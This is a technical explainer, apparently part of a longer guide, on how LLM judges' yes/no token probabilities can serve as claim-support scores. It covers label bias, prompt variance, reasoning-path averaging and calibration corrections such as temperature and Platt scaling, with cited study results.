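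Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight open models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, starting each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points, and calibration improved too. The table compares prefilling with a stricter instruction for four of the models, using their accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | Standard prompt | Stricter instruction | Prefilled answer |
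|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

The instruction produced most of the gain for Gemma 2 but made Mistral Nemo worse, while prefilling helped all four models. Prefilling can still reduce accuracy on particular tasks, as it did for Gemma 7B on a benchmark of moral decisions, where accuracy fell from 77.5 to 64.3. If a service doesn't accept prefilled replies, the software has to search the output for the verdict and read the probabilities there.

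### Models prefer some labels to others

A model may give one label a higher probability than another regardless of what the labels mean. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, measured this by asking four open models whether a statement was true or false, with A for true and B for false. They then swapped the options and measured how much the probability of the same answer changed. The average change was 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

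The exchange changes the order of the options as well as their letters, so these figures combine a preference for a letter with a preference for a position. Qwen's low figure may also understate its preference, because its scores are heavily saturated and even a large change in log-odds may hardly move them.

The remedy is to run each claim in both orders and average the results. Suppose a claim would have log-odds of 1 without any label preference, and the model's preference for A adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer has that letter. If A means "supported", the log-odds are 1.5 and the score is 0.82. If B means "supported", the log-odds are 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The gap of 0.20 between the scores is about as large as Llama's average change. Averaging the two log-odds gives exactly 1, or a score of 0.73, while averaging the two scores gives 0.72. Either method doubles the number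 of calls.

Plaud and colleagues instead chose the order at random for each question, which requires no extra computation and roughly cancels the preference across a dataset. That suited their goal of measuring calibration, but each individual score still contains the preference. For ranking claims, a random order can be worse than a fixed one. In the example above, a fixed order adds 0.5 to every claim's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, while a random order adds 0.5 to some scores and subtracts it from others.

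"Yes" and "No" are harder to swap because they already have meanings. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) approximated a swap with a sentiment task in which "Yes" meant positive in one version of the question and "No" meant positive in another. The models were biased towards "No". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used nine classification tasks on legal documents, two of them natural language inference, and also found a bias towards "No" in English.

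Models differ in which answer they favour. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences that resemble entailment. In one, the model reads that Savir is probably going to be at a party and has to say whether it is true that Savir might be there. Some models strongly favoured "Yes" and others "No". The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. Balanced accuracy averages the same two figures, so they have to be reported separately to show which way a judge leans.

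One possible correction is to also ask the opposite question, reverse its score and average the two, but negation introduces errors of its own. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning but differently worded negation, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". It is safer to use A and B as the answers, in both orders, or to keep yes and no and choose the threshold using labelled claims.

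### Few-shot examples pull the score towards their own labels

Solved examples show the judge how to decide, but their labels also affect the score directly. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in GPT-3, mostly by having it classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model favoured labels that were common among the examples, and favoured labels near the end of the prompt even more. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 also preferred words that are common in ordinary text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

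A single example can have this effect on a chat model too. Wang, Ma and colleagues included a dummy question ending in "Answer: C" in one prompt to show the answer format. Llama 2 70B's first-token probabilities then favoured C on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without the example. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so the example distorted the probabilities more than the text.

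Recent entailment judges seem less sensitive to the choice of examples, since Seo and colleagues' results changed little between sets. But they measured hard labels, and a support score can change a lot without crossing 0.5. The user can include equal numbers of yes and no examples and mix their order without extra calls. With a few extra calls, the user can also average the score over several orders.

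### Correcting the score with an empty case

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, *contextual calibration*, that needs no labelled data. It replaces the case to be judged with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability. In their example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review, which they attributed to biases from the prompt and the model itself. Dividing each label's probability for the real case by its probability for the content-free input removes this bias.

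Suppose a yes/no judge gives the empty case a score of 0.7 and a claim a score of 0.8. Dividing gives 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.143 for yes and 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667 for no. The corrected score is 1.143 / (1.143 + 0.667), or 0.63. With *s* for the claim's score and *e* for the empty case's score, the corrected score *s′* is

$$s' = \frac{s/e}{s/e + (1-s)/(1-e)}$$

In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{e}{1-e}$$

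The claim's log-odds are 1.39 and the empty case's are 0.85, which leaves 0.54, and the sigmoid of 0.54 is again 0.63. The next table applies the same correction to three claims:

| Claim | Original score | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.44 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

Claim A changes from accepted to rejected, but the order of the claims and the AUROC stay the same because the correction subtracts the same constant from every claim's log-odds. It only moves the threshold, so a corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.7. Contextual calibration therefore has no effect on rankings made with one fixed prompt. But if different claims get different examples, each prompt has its own constant, and the correction can change the ranking.

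It is hard to find an input that an entailment judge should score 0.5. An empty film review is neither positive nor negative, but in a two-class scheme, if the source has no information about the claim, the answer is clearly no. Using "N/A" for both texts causes the opposite problem, because "N/A" seems to follow from "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this biased the prediction towards entailment.

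They instead estimate the constant from real cases, a method called *batch calibration*. For a yes/no judge, this amounts to averaging the log-odds over a batch of unlabelled claims and subtracting that average from each claim's log-odds. About ten cases were enough for it to work well. The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with one example per class. RTE is a set of entailment pairs, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question.

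| Task | Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | PaLM 2-S | 80.9 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| RTE | PaLM 2-L | 75.1 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 82.5 |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-L | 64.7 | 69.7 | 87.9 |

Contextual calibration helped the larger model on both tasks but cost the smaller one 24 points on QNLI. Batch calibration improved all four results.

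Batch calibration can wrongly reject supported claims when most claims in the batch are supported, as they often are in practice. It subtracts the batch's average log-odds to correct for a preference for yes, but a high share of supported claims also raises that average. Suppose nine of ten claims are supported, with log-odds of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the unsupported one has −2. A threshold of 0 classifies all ten correctly. The average is 1.6, so after batch calibration the three claims with log-odds of 1 drop to −0.6, and the judge rejects them.

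Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that uses labelled cases to decide how much of the average to subtract. With two labels, that amounts to choosing a threshold, which the user could do directly. A good threshold can recover much of the lost accuracy. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive at a threshold of 0.5, but raising it to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

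### Rewording the prompt changes the score

A prompt with balanced examples and a clear answer format is still only one of many ways to ask the same question. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus rephrase each of a set of judge prompts in four ways. People who compared the versions mostly agreed that they asked for the same task. Five models then used each version to judge dialogues, answers and summaries, at a temperature near zero to remove almost all randomness from the output.

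Verdicts from five runs of the same prompt agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the rephrasings, the average kappa was 0.40 according to the results table but 0.24 according to the text. People who followed the same rephrased instructions reached 0.80.

The task closest to entailment was the most stable. Models rated from 1 to 5 how well an answer followed from the evidence, and the average kappa was 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5. Yes/no questions about dialogue quality, such as whether a reply was interesting, had average kappas between 0.26 and 0.39. Stability seems to depend more on whether the question is checkable than on whether the answer format is simple.

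The prompt's wording can also change which system looks best. When a judge rated the correctness of four systems' answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the systems changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The comparison used only 100 answers at a time, so some of the systems may have been nearly tied.

Hard labels hide smaller changes in the score. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured these changes directly in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They had seven models label images, some accompanied by text, as unsafe (U) or safe (S). The score had the same form as a support score, with U and S in place of yes and no. They wrote 15 versions of the prompt and asked for the label as the first token in each. The standard deviation of one input's 15 scores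 averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An entailment judge may be more stable, which a user can check by running a few hundred claims through three or four wordings of the prompt.

Most of this variation came from small differences in wording. The 15 prompts fell into three groups according to whether the model could add an explanation or other text after the label. Differences within these groups accounted for 87% of the variance. The models also made more mistakes on inputs whose scores varied more.

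### What averaging over prompts gains

Averaging the scores from several wordings of the prompt reduces the effect of any one wording. Suppose an unsupported claim gets a score of 0.99 from one prompt and 0.40 from another. The average, 0.695, is still wrong but much less confident than 0.99. *Log loss* measures the benefit. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over all cases. The two separate scores have losses of 4.61 and 0.51, which average 2.56, while the averaged score has a loss of 1.19.

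In Weng and colleagues' tests, averaging the scores from 15 prompts gave a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In all 14, a typical single prompt had a higher log loss than a constant score of 0.5, because its wrong answers had such extreme scores. Averaging three prompts gave 60% of the improvement from averaging all 15, and averaging five gave 76%.

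Averaging scores across prompts can give a very different result from averaging log-odds. If three prompts give 0.9999, 0.3 and 0.3, the average score is 0.53. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a score gives 0.92, because the one extreme value outweighs the other two. When a saturated judge is given different wordings of a prompt, it is safer to average the scores, as Weng and colleagues did.

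A majority vote is an alternative when only hard labels are available. In Subasic and colleagues' data, verdicts shared by more than half of the five prompts correlated best with human ratings, at 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a plain average. But the vote left out cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers filled those in with the average, the vote beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. Voting may also change little for yes/no questions, because the original prompt already matched the majority in 94.7% of cases.

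The prompts we average over can differ in more than their wording. Four prompts could combine two wordings with both orders of A and B, and each could list the solved examples in a different order. Averaging over the same four calls would then also reduce the bias from label preference and from the examples.

Averaging is less useful for someone who has labelled data. Weng and colleagues also used labelled examples from one benchmark to choose a prompt and fit a curve that rescaled its scores, and they rescaled the 15-prompt average in the same way. The table shows the log loss on new cases from that benchmark and on a second benchmark, averaged over the seven models:

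| Score | Calls per input | Same benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, chosen and rescaled | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, rescaled | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On the benchmark that supplied the labels, a single rescaled prompt performed best and needed the fewest calls. On the second benchmark, averaging rescaled scores over several prompts worked better for six of the seven models. The extra calls are therefore most worthwhile when the judge will be used on sources unlike those in the labelled data.

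A lower log loss doesn't necessarily mean that the judge catches more errors. When each threshold was set to flag about 5% of safe inputs by mistake, the plain average caught 29.7% of the unsafe inputs in the first benchmark, and a single prompt chosen for that threshold caught 30.7%. In the second benchmark, the same thresholds flagged 16% to 17% of safe inputs, with or without averaging, so the threshold needs rechecking whenever the kind of source changes.

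## What happens to the score when the judge reasons first?

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, because the prompt asks for it or because developers trained them to. This can improve the verdict, but it also changes what the verdict's probability measures. If the model has already written "The source gives a different date, so it does not support the claim," then "No" is almost certain to follow.

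A probability of 0.99 at that point mostly shows that the verdict fits the reasoning above it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a token's probability as a measure of how strictly the earlier reasoning entails it, not of whether it is correct. The 0.99 also doesn't show how likely the model was to reason differently. On another run, the same model might have treated the two dates as referring to different events and given "yes" just as high a probability.

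### Adding up the lines of reasoning

A score that takes this into account has to cover every line of reasoning the model might write. Let *x* be the prompt, including the source and claim, and let *r* be one line of reasoning. The probability that the judge ends with yes is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r)$$

Each term is the probability of writing that line, times the probability of yes once the model has written it. Nobody can list all the possible lines, so the usual approach, which *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses, is to sample a limited number. If the software draws *K* lines at random and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the support score at the end of line *k*, the estimate is a plain average:

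$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The average needs no extra weights, because likely lines turn up more often in the sample.

Suppose three sampled lines end with scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03. Their average, 0.67, is a rough estimate of the sum above because there are so few lines, but a single run that produced the first line would have given 0.99. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.84, which isn't an estimate of that sum. The lines have to be sampled randomly, normally at a temperature of 1, because at a temperature of 0 the model writes much the same line every time.

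When nearly every line ends close to 0 or 1, the average is almost the same as the share of lines that end in yes, which is two out of three here. The token probabilities then add little information beyond a count of the verdicts.

Averaging over several lines of reasoning can rank claims much better. Suppose 90% of lines end in yes for every supported claim and 40% for every unsupported one, and the judge is nearly certain of each answer. One line per claim gives an AUROC of 0.75, no better than a hard label. Three lines per claim raise it to 0.91, and with enough lines it approaches 1. The gain will usually be smaller in practice because real claims vary much more.

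### How much reasoning narrows the score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the narrowing directly. They had models judge the quality of chatbot responses, with and without first writing a brief explanation, and computed the standard deviation of the probability distribution over the possible judgments, which ran from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o rated single responses from RewardBench, a set of human preferences, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

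The effect was larger when GPT-4o chose the better of two responses, a task closer to giving a yes/no verdict. The average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. For a single choice between two options, those values correspond to probabilities of about 0.996 and 0.999996 for the more likely option.

Saturated scores often still rank claims well, but *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that reasoning can destroy the ranking too. It tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and used the spread of the answer's token probabilities to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.899 for the version that answers directly and 0.492, about chance, for the version that reasons first. The spread of token probabilities within the reasoning still predicted errors (AUROC 0.786), as did the length of the reasoning (0.776). The two versions were also trained differently, so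 reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

### When the direct score beats the reasoned one

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the most likely judgment or the probability-weighted mean agrees better with human preferences. For a yes/no judge, these would be the hard label and the support score, respectively. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three ways of asking, and several sets of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench.

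When judges scored responses and the researchers used the mean, judging without reasoning was more accurate than judging with it in 30 of 40 cases. All of these tasks concerned the quality of responses, not whether a source supports a claim. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench when each judge rated responses separately from 1 to 9:

| Judge | Most likely rating, with reasoning | Most likely rating, direct | Mean rating, with reasoning | Mean rating, direct |
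|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when responses were scored by their most likely rating, and by 6.5 points when they were scored by the mean. This suggests that reasoning did little harm to the most likely ratings and mainly removed the finer differences that the mean captures. Those differences matter because the most likely ratings often tie. Without reasoning, Llama gave both responses the same most likely rating in 35% of pairs, and the right response had the higher mean in 69% of those.

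However, the test put reasoning at a disadvantage, because each judge wrote only one explanation, always choosing the most likely next token. Wang and colleagues didn't average scores over several explanations, so their results show only that a direct score often beats a score taken after one explanation. Reasoning helped most of the judges when choosing between two responses. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4.

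Models trained to reason at length may gain more than models that write a brief explanation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges scored 84.45 with their reasoning mode on and 75.57 with it off on a multilingual version of RewardBench. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the two modes in small Qwen3 models and found that picking the better mode for each case helps less as models grow, because large models already judge well without reasoning.

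### Averaging over 32 lines

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) put the sum over lines of reasoning into practice. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. The verifier writes a step-by-step check, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The final score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled checks.

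In one test problem, someone spends 90 minutes of a 7.5-hour project on editing. The proposed solution divides 90 by 7.5 and concludes that editing took 12% of the time, but the correct answer is 20%. A conventional verifier, which gives a score without reasoning, scored this solution 0.84. The 32 reasoned checks averaged 0.2498, almost exactly 8/32. We would expect that average if eight checks had accepted the solution with near certainty and 24 had rejected it. A single check would then have had about a one-in-four chance of ending with a confident yes.

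Using the reasoning verifier to choose among several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of school arithmetic problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Averaging just two sampled checks worked better than using the single check written at a temperature of 0. But these verifiers had special training, and working through the steps matters more in mathematics than for most claims about a text.

### A small verifier trained to reason

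In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) tested reasoning on entailment itself. They had GPT-4o mini write reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set, and kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the human label. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, to write its reasoning before its verdict.

The resulting model, ThinknCheck, had a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on the benchmark's test set, compared with 77.4 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Gemma fine-tuned on verdicts alone scored 57.5. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma scored 55.7 when it answered directly and 51.4 when prompted to reason. So reasoning lowered the small model's score until it was trained to reason about this task.

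The 20.6-point gap between the two fine-tuned versions probably exaggerates the value of reasoning. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck is smaller and answers directly, yet it scored 74.7 on the benchmark's original ten datasets. A model of this size can therefore learn the task without reasoning, and something else may have gone wrong in the verdict-only training. That version's balanced accuracy on SciFact was 21.7, far below the 50 expected from guessing, possibly because its output was unreadable.

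The comparison with MiniCheck is also doubtful. ThinknCheck's training claims came from the same collection as its test claims, which gave it an advantage. On SciFact, Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 64.7 for ThinknCheck and exactly 50.0 for MiniCheck 7B. But on Seo and colleagues' sample of SciFact, the same MiniCheck model had a macro F1 of 89.8. Different samples or measures probably don't explain so large a gap between MiniCheck's two scores.

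ThinknCheck was most accurate with medium-length reasoning. It tended to accept too many claims when its reasoning was very short and reject too many when it was very long. Harder claims may lead to longer reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short might not help. Reasoning also did little to help with arithmetic the model couldn't do. On claims based on school arithmetic problems, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing.

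### Larger judges gain less

Larger models have shown much smaller gains on source-claim pairs. Seo and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on the output of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Do Rosario and Atef ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort. The table sets these results beside ThinknCheck's:

| Study | Judge | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
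|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, untrained | Balanced accuracy | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| Rao and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy | 57.5 | 78.1 |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Macro F1 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Seo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | Macro F1 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Do Rosario and Atef | GPT-6 Astra | Balanced accuracy | 73.8 | 74.1 |

Neither of the last two studies compares extended reasoning with none. Seo and colleagues' prompt led the ordinary models to explain their verdicts too, so the gains of 1.7 and 3.6 points come from longer reasoning or from the extra training. In the other study, GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning tokens in 407 of 495 calls at low effort and a median of only 21 at high effort, and the prompt instructed it not to write out any reasoning. Higher effort reduced the unsupported claims it accepted from 28 to 26 out of 198.

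Seo and colleagues trained their own verifier, ClearCheck, both to answer directly and to reason first, which allows a cleaner comparison. It was equally accurate either way. Their best judge overall was a reasoning model, o1 with few-shot examples, but that doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a reasoning verifier and raised its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8 to 75.7. Both figures are with reasoning on, so the difference between them measures the effect of the fine-tuning.

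The type of claim may explain why the gains are small. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) classified the reasoning that GPT-4o mini wrote for LLM-AggreFact. Most of it consisted of finding a passage and matching it to the claim. Checking a sequence of steps was rare, at no more than about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. But the study left out the 21% of claims where the model disagreed with the human label, and some of those may have needed more reasoning.

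One example shows where reasoning can help. The source gives the boiling point of water as 212F, and the claim gives it as 100C. MiniCheck 7B rejected the claim, while a small reasoning verifier converted the units and accepted it, although it first wrongly stated that 100C equals 100F.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar divide between tasks that require reading and tasks that require working something out. They compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra at low effort. When checking 3,000 answers against supplied evidence, Jev was right 87.3% of the time and Astra 88.4%. Jev trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so these gaps aren't an exact measure of the effect of reasoning.

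### When to reason, and what it costs

A direct answer is the better starting point when a reader could settle the claim by finding the right passage, especially if the user wants to rank many claims. Reasoning first is more likely to be worth the extra computation when the claim requires a calculation, a unit conversion or facts from several places. If the user also needs a graded score, the judge should reason through the claim several times, and the software should average the resulting scores.

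Do Rosario and Atef's token counts and costs imply that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Their prompts averaged 843 tokens. If a line of reasoning with its verdict takes 300 tokens, the costs work out as follows:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, as measured | $8.93 |
| One line of reasoning | $23 |
| Eight lines, paying for the prompt each time | $187 |
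| Eight lines, paying for the prompt once | $128 |

Astra's token probabilities aren't available, so the average would be the share of yes verdicts. With an open model, the software can process the prompt once and reuse the result each time, but the model still has to write all eight lines.

Reasoning only about the doubtful claims would cost less. Li and colleagues used Jev's answer when its probability was high and sent the remaining cases to Astra. On 1,610 pairs of chatbot responses, this sent 31% to Astra, cost 41% as much as using Astra for everything, and was 0.9 points more accurate. The evidence for source-claim pairs is weaker. Do Rosario and Atef's version matched Astra's balanced accuracy at about a third of the cost, but sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well. With only 495 claims, they could have missed a small benefit from choosing the doubtful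 ones.

Someone who wants both a graded score and an explanation can ask the model for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards. The later text can't change the probabilities at the verdict position, so the score is the same as for a direct answer. But the explanation can't improve the verdict either, and the model may justify a wrong one.

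## Can the score be read as a probability?

People take a support score of 0.8 to mean that there is an 80% chance the claim is supported, that 80% of annotators would say yes, or that 80% of the claim is supported. *Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that researchers have used models' probabilities both to measure confidence and to estimate how annotators would split.

Suppose the source is "After a three-hour meeting on Tuesday, the council approved the new bridge", and the claim is "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday after a long meeting". Annotators may disagree about whether three hours is long. If 60% of them think it is, 60% will accept the claim.

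The chance that a dataset labels the claim as supported depends on how the dataset gets its labels. With one annotator picked at random, the chance is 60%. With a majority vote of three annotators, it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%, and with 101 annotators it is about 98%. The claim also has five details: who approved something, what they approved, on which day, that a meeting came first, and that the meeting was long. Four of these are clearly supported, so at least 80% of the details are supported.

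If the claim is changed to "The council approved the new bridge on Wednesday after a three-hour meeting", four of its five details (80%) are still supported. But every careful annotator would reject the claim because the date is wrong, so the probability that it is supported drops to almost zero.

### Measuring calibration error

Checking whether scores match the chance of support takes labelled claims. The user sorts them into *bins* by score, then compares the mean score in each bin with the share of its claims that are supported. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of claims:

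$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,q_b - \bar{s}_b\,\right|$$

*N* is the total number of claims, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number in bin *b*, *q<sub>b</sub>* the share of those that are supported, and *s̄<sub>b</sub>* their mean score. Here is an invented example with 200 claims:

| Scores | Claims | Mean score | Share supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
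| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

The ECE is (60 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.13) / 200, or 0.119. This judge is overconfident at both ends, as is usual with saturated scores.

Some studies bin claims by the judge's confidence in whichever label it chose, but ECE computed this way can miss a bias towards yes. Suppose a judge scores half the claims 0.88 and the other half 0.18, and 80% of the first half and 10% of the second are supported. Both scores are 0.08 too high, so the ECE defined above is 0.08. But the judge is 88% confident in its yes answers, which are right 80% of the time, and 82% confident in its no answers, which are right 90% of the time. If both groups fall in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, confidence and accuracy both average 0.85, so the ECE is 0.

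Small samples have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested the decision model Jev on benchmarks of AI failures such as deception and hallucination, with about 160 cases per benchmark. Its median ECE was 0.168, but a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.074 on the same data. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) relies mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins, on the grounds that it is more stable than ECE.

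A low ECE also doesn't mean that a judge separates good claims from bad ones. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.083, ranked fourth by AUROC. The prompted judge did badly on both measures, with an ECE of 0.392 and a rank of fifth by AUROC.

### How large the error is in practice

The closest measurements to this task come from radiology. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, asked models whether the conclusion of a scan report was consistent with its findings. They treated 3,000 real reports as consistent and made 8,500 inconsistent versions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" in the conclusion. The next table gives the ECE of their few-shot judges and trained models, along with results from two related tasks:

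| Study | Judge | Task | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warr and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, few-shot | Radiology conclusions | 0.085 |
| Warr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, few-shot | Radiology conclusions | 0.137 |
| Warr and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, few-shot | Radiology conclusions | 0.185 |
| Warr and colleagues | Small trained models | Radiology conclusions | 0.027–0.033 |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | Hallucination (LLM-AggreFact, SummEdits) | 0.066–0.116 |

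The small models had trained on the same kinds of artificial error, so they would probably do worse on real mistakes. Jev's developer trained it specifically to give calibrated probabilities. The benchmarks averaged fewer than 200 cases each, so some of Jev's error may be due to chance.

Prompted models can be much worse calibrated. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested open models on five classification tasks, including the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The usual token-based scores had an average ECE of 0.223. Gemma 4 31B, one of the most accurate models, had an error rate of 20.2% and an ECE of 0.196 under one method. A model that assigns probability 1 to every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so Gemma's scores overstated its accuracy almost as much as if they had all been 1. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was less accurate but had an ECE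 of only 0.053 under its best scoring rule, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Calibration errors can be even larger in fact-checking. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities have an ECE of 0.37 on SciFact and 0.41 on HoVer. But fact-checking also depends on what the model already knows, so these figures are a poor guide to the errors it makes when judging support.

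Training may cause some of this overconfidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training on human preferences may make a model's probabilities less reliable. The division that produces the support score may also contribute. *The Silent Vote* (2026) argues that keeping only the permitted labels and rescaling their probabilities makes a model look more certain than it is.

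### Three ways to correct the score

*Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds by the same positive number, the temperature *T*:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

The software chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss or ECE on labelled claims. This *T* has nothing to do with randomness in the model's output, although the arithmetic is the same. With *T* = 2.5, the log-odds are multiplied by 0.4:

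| Original score | Log-odds | Log-odds × 0.4 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.89 | −1.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 3.68 | 0.98 |

Corrections of this size are realistic. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3 on two-choice questions about latitude. At that temperature, 0.98 becomes 0.76.

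Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a judge that says yes too often. *Platt scaling* adds a constant to fix this:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = −0.8, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.68 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.31. Contextual calibration, described earlier, is the same formula with *a* fixed at 1 and *b* estimated without labels.

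The constant in Platt scaling can make a big difference. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) corrected the confidence that small models stated in words when answering questions. For Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.008. Temperature scaling can lower a high score to 0.5 but no further, so we would expect an error of about 0.3 if only about 20% of the answers were right.

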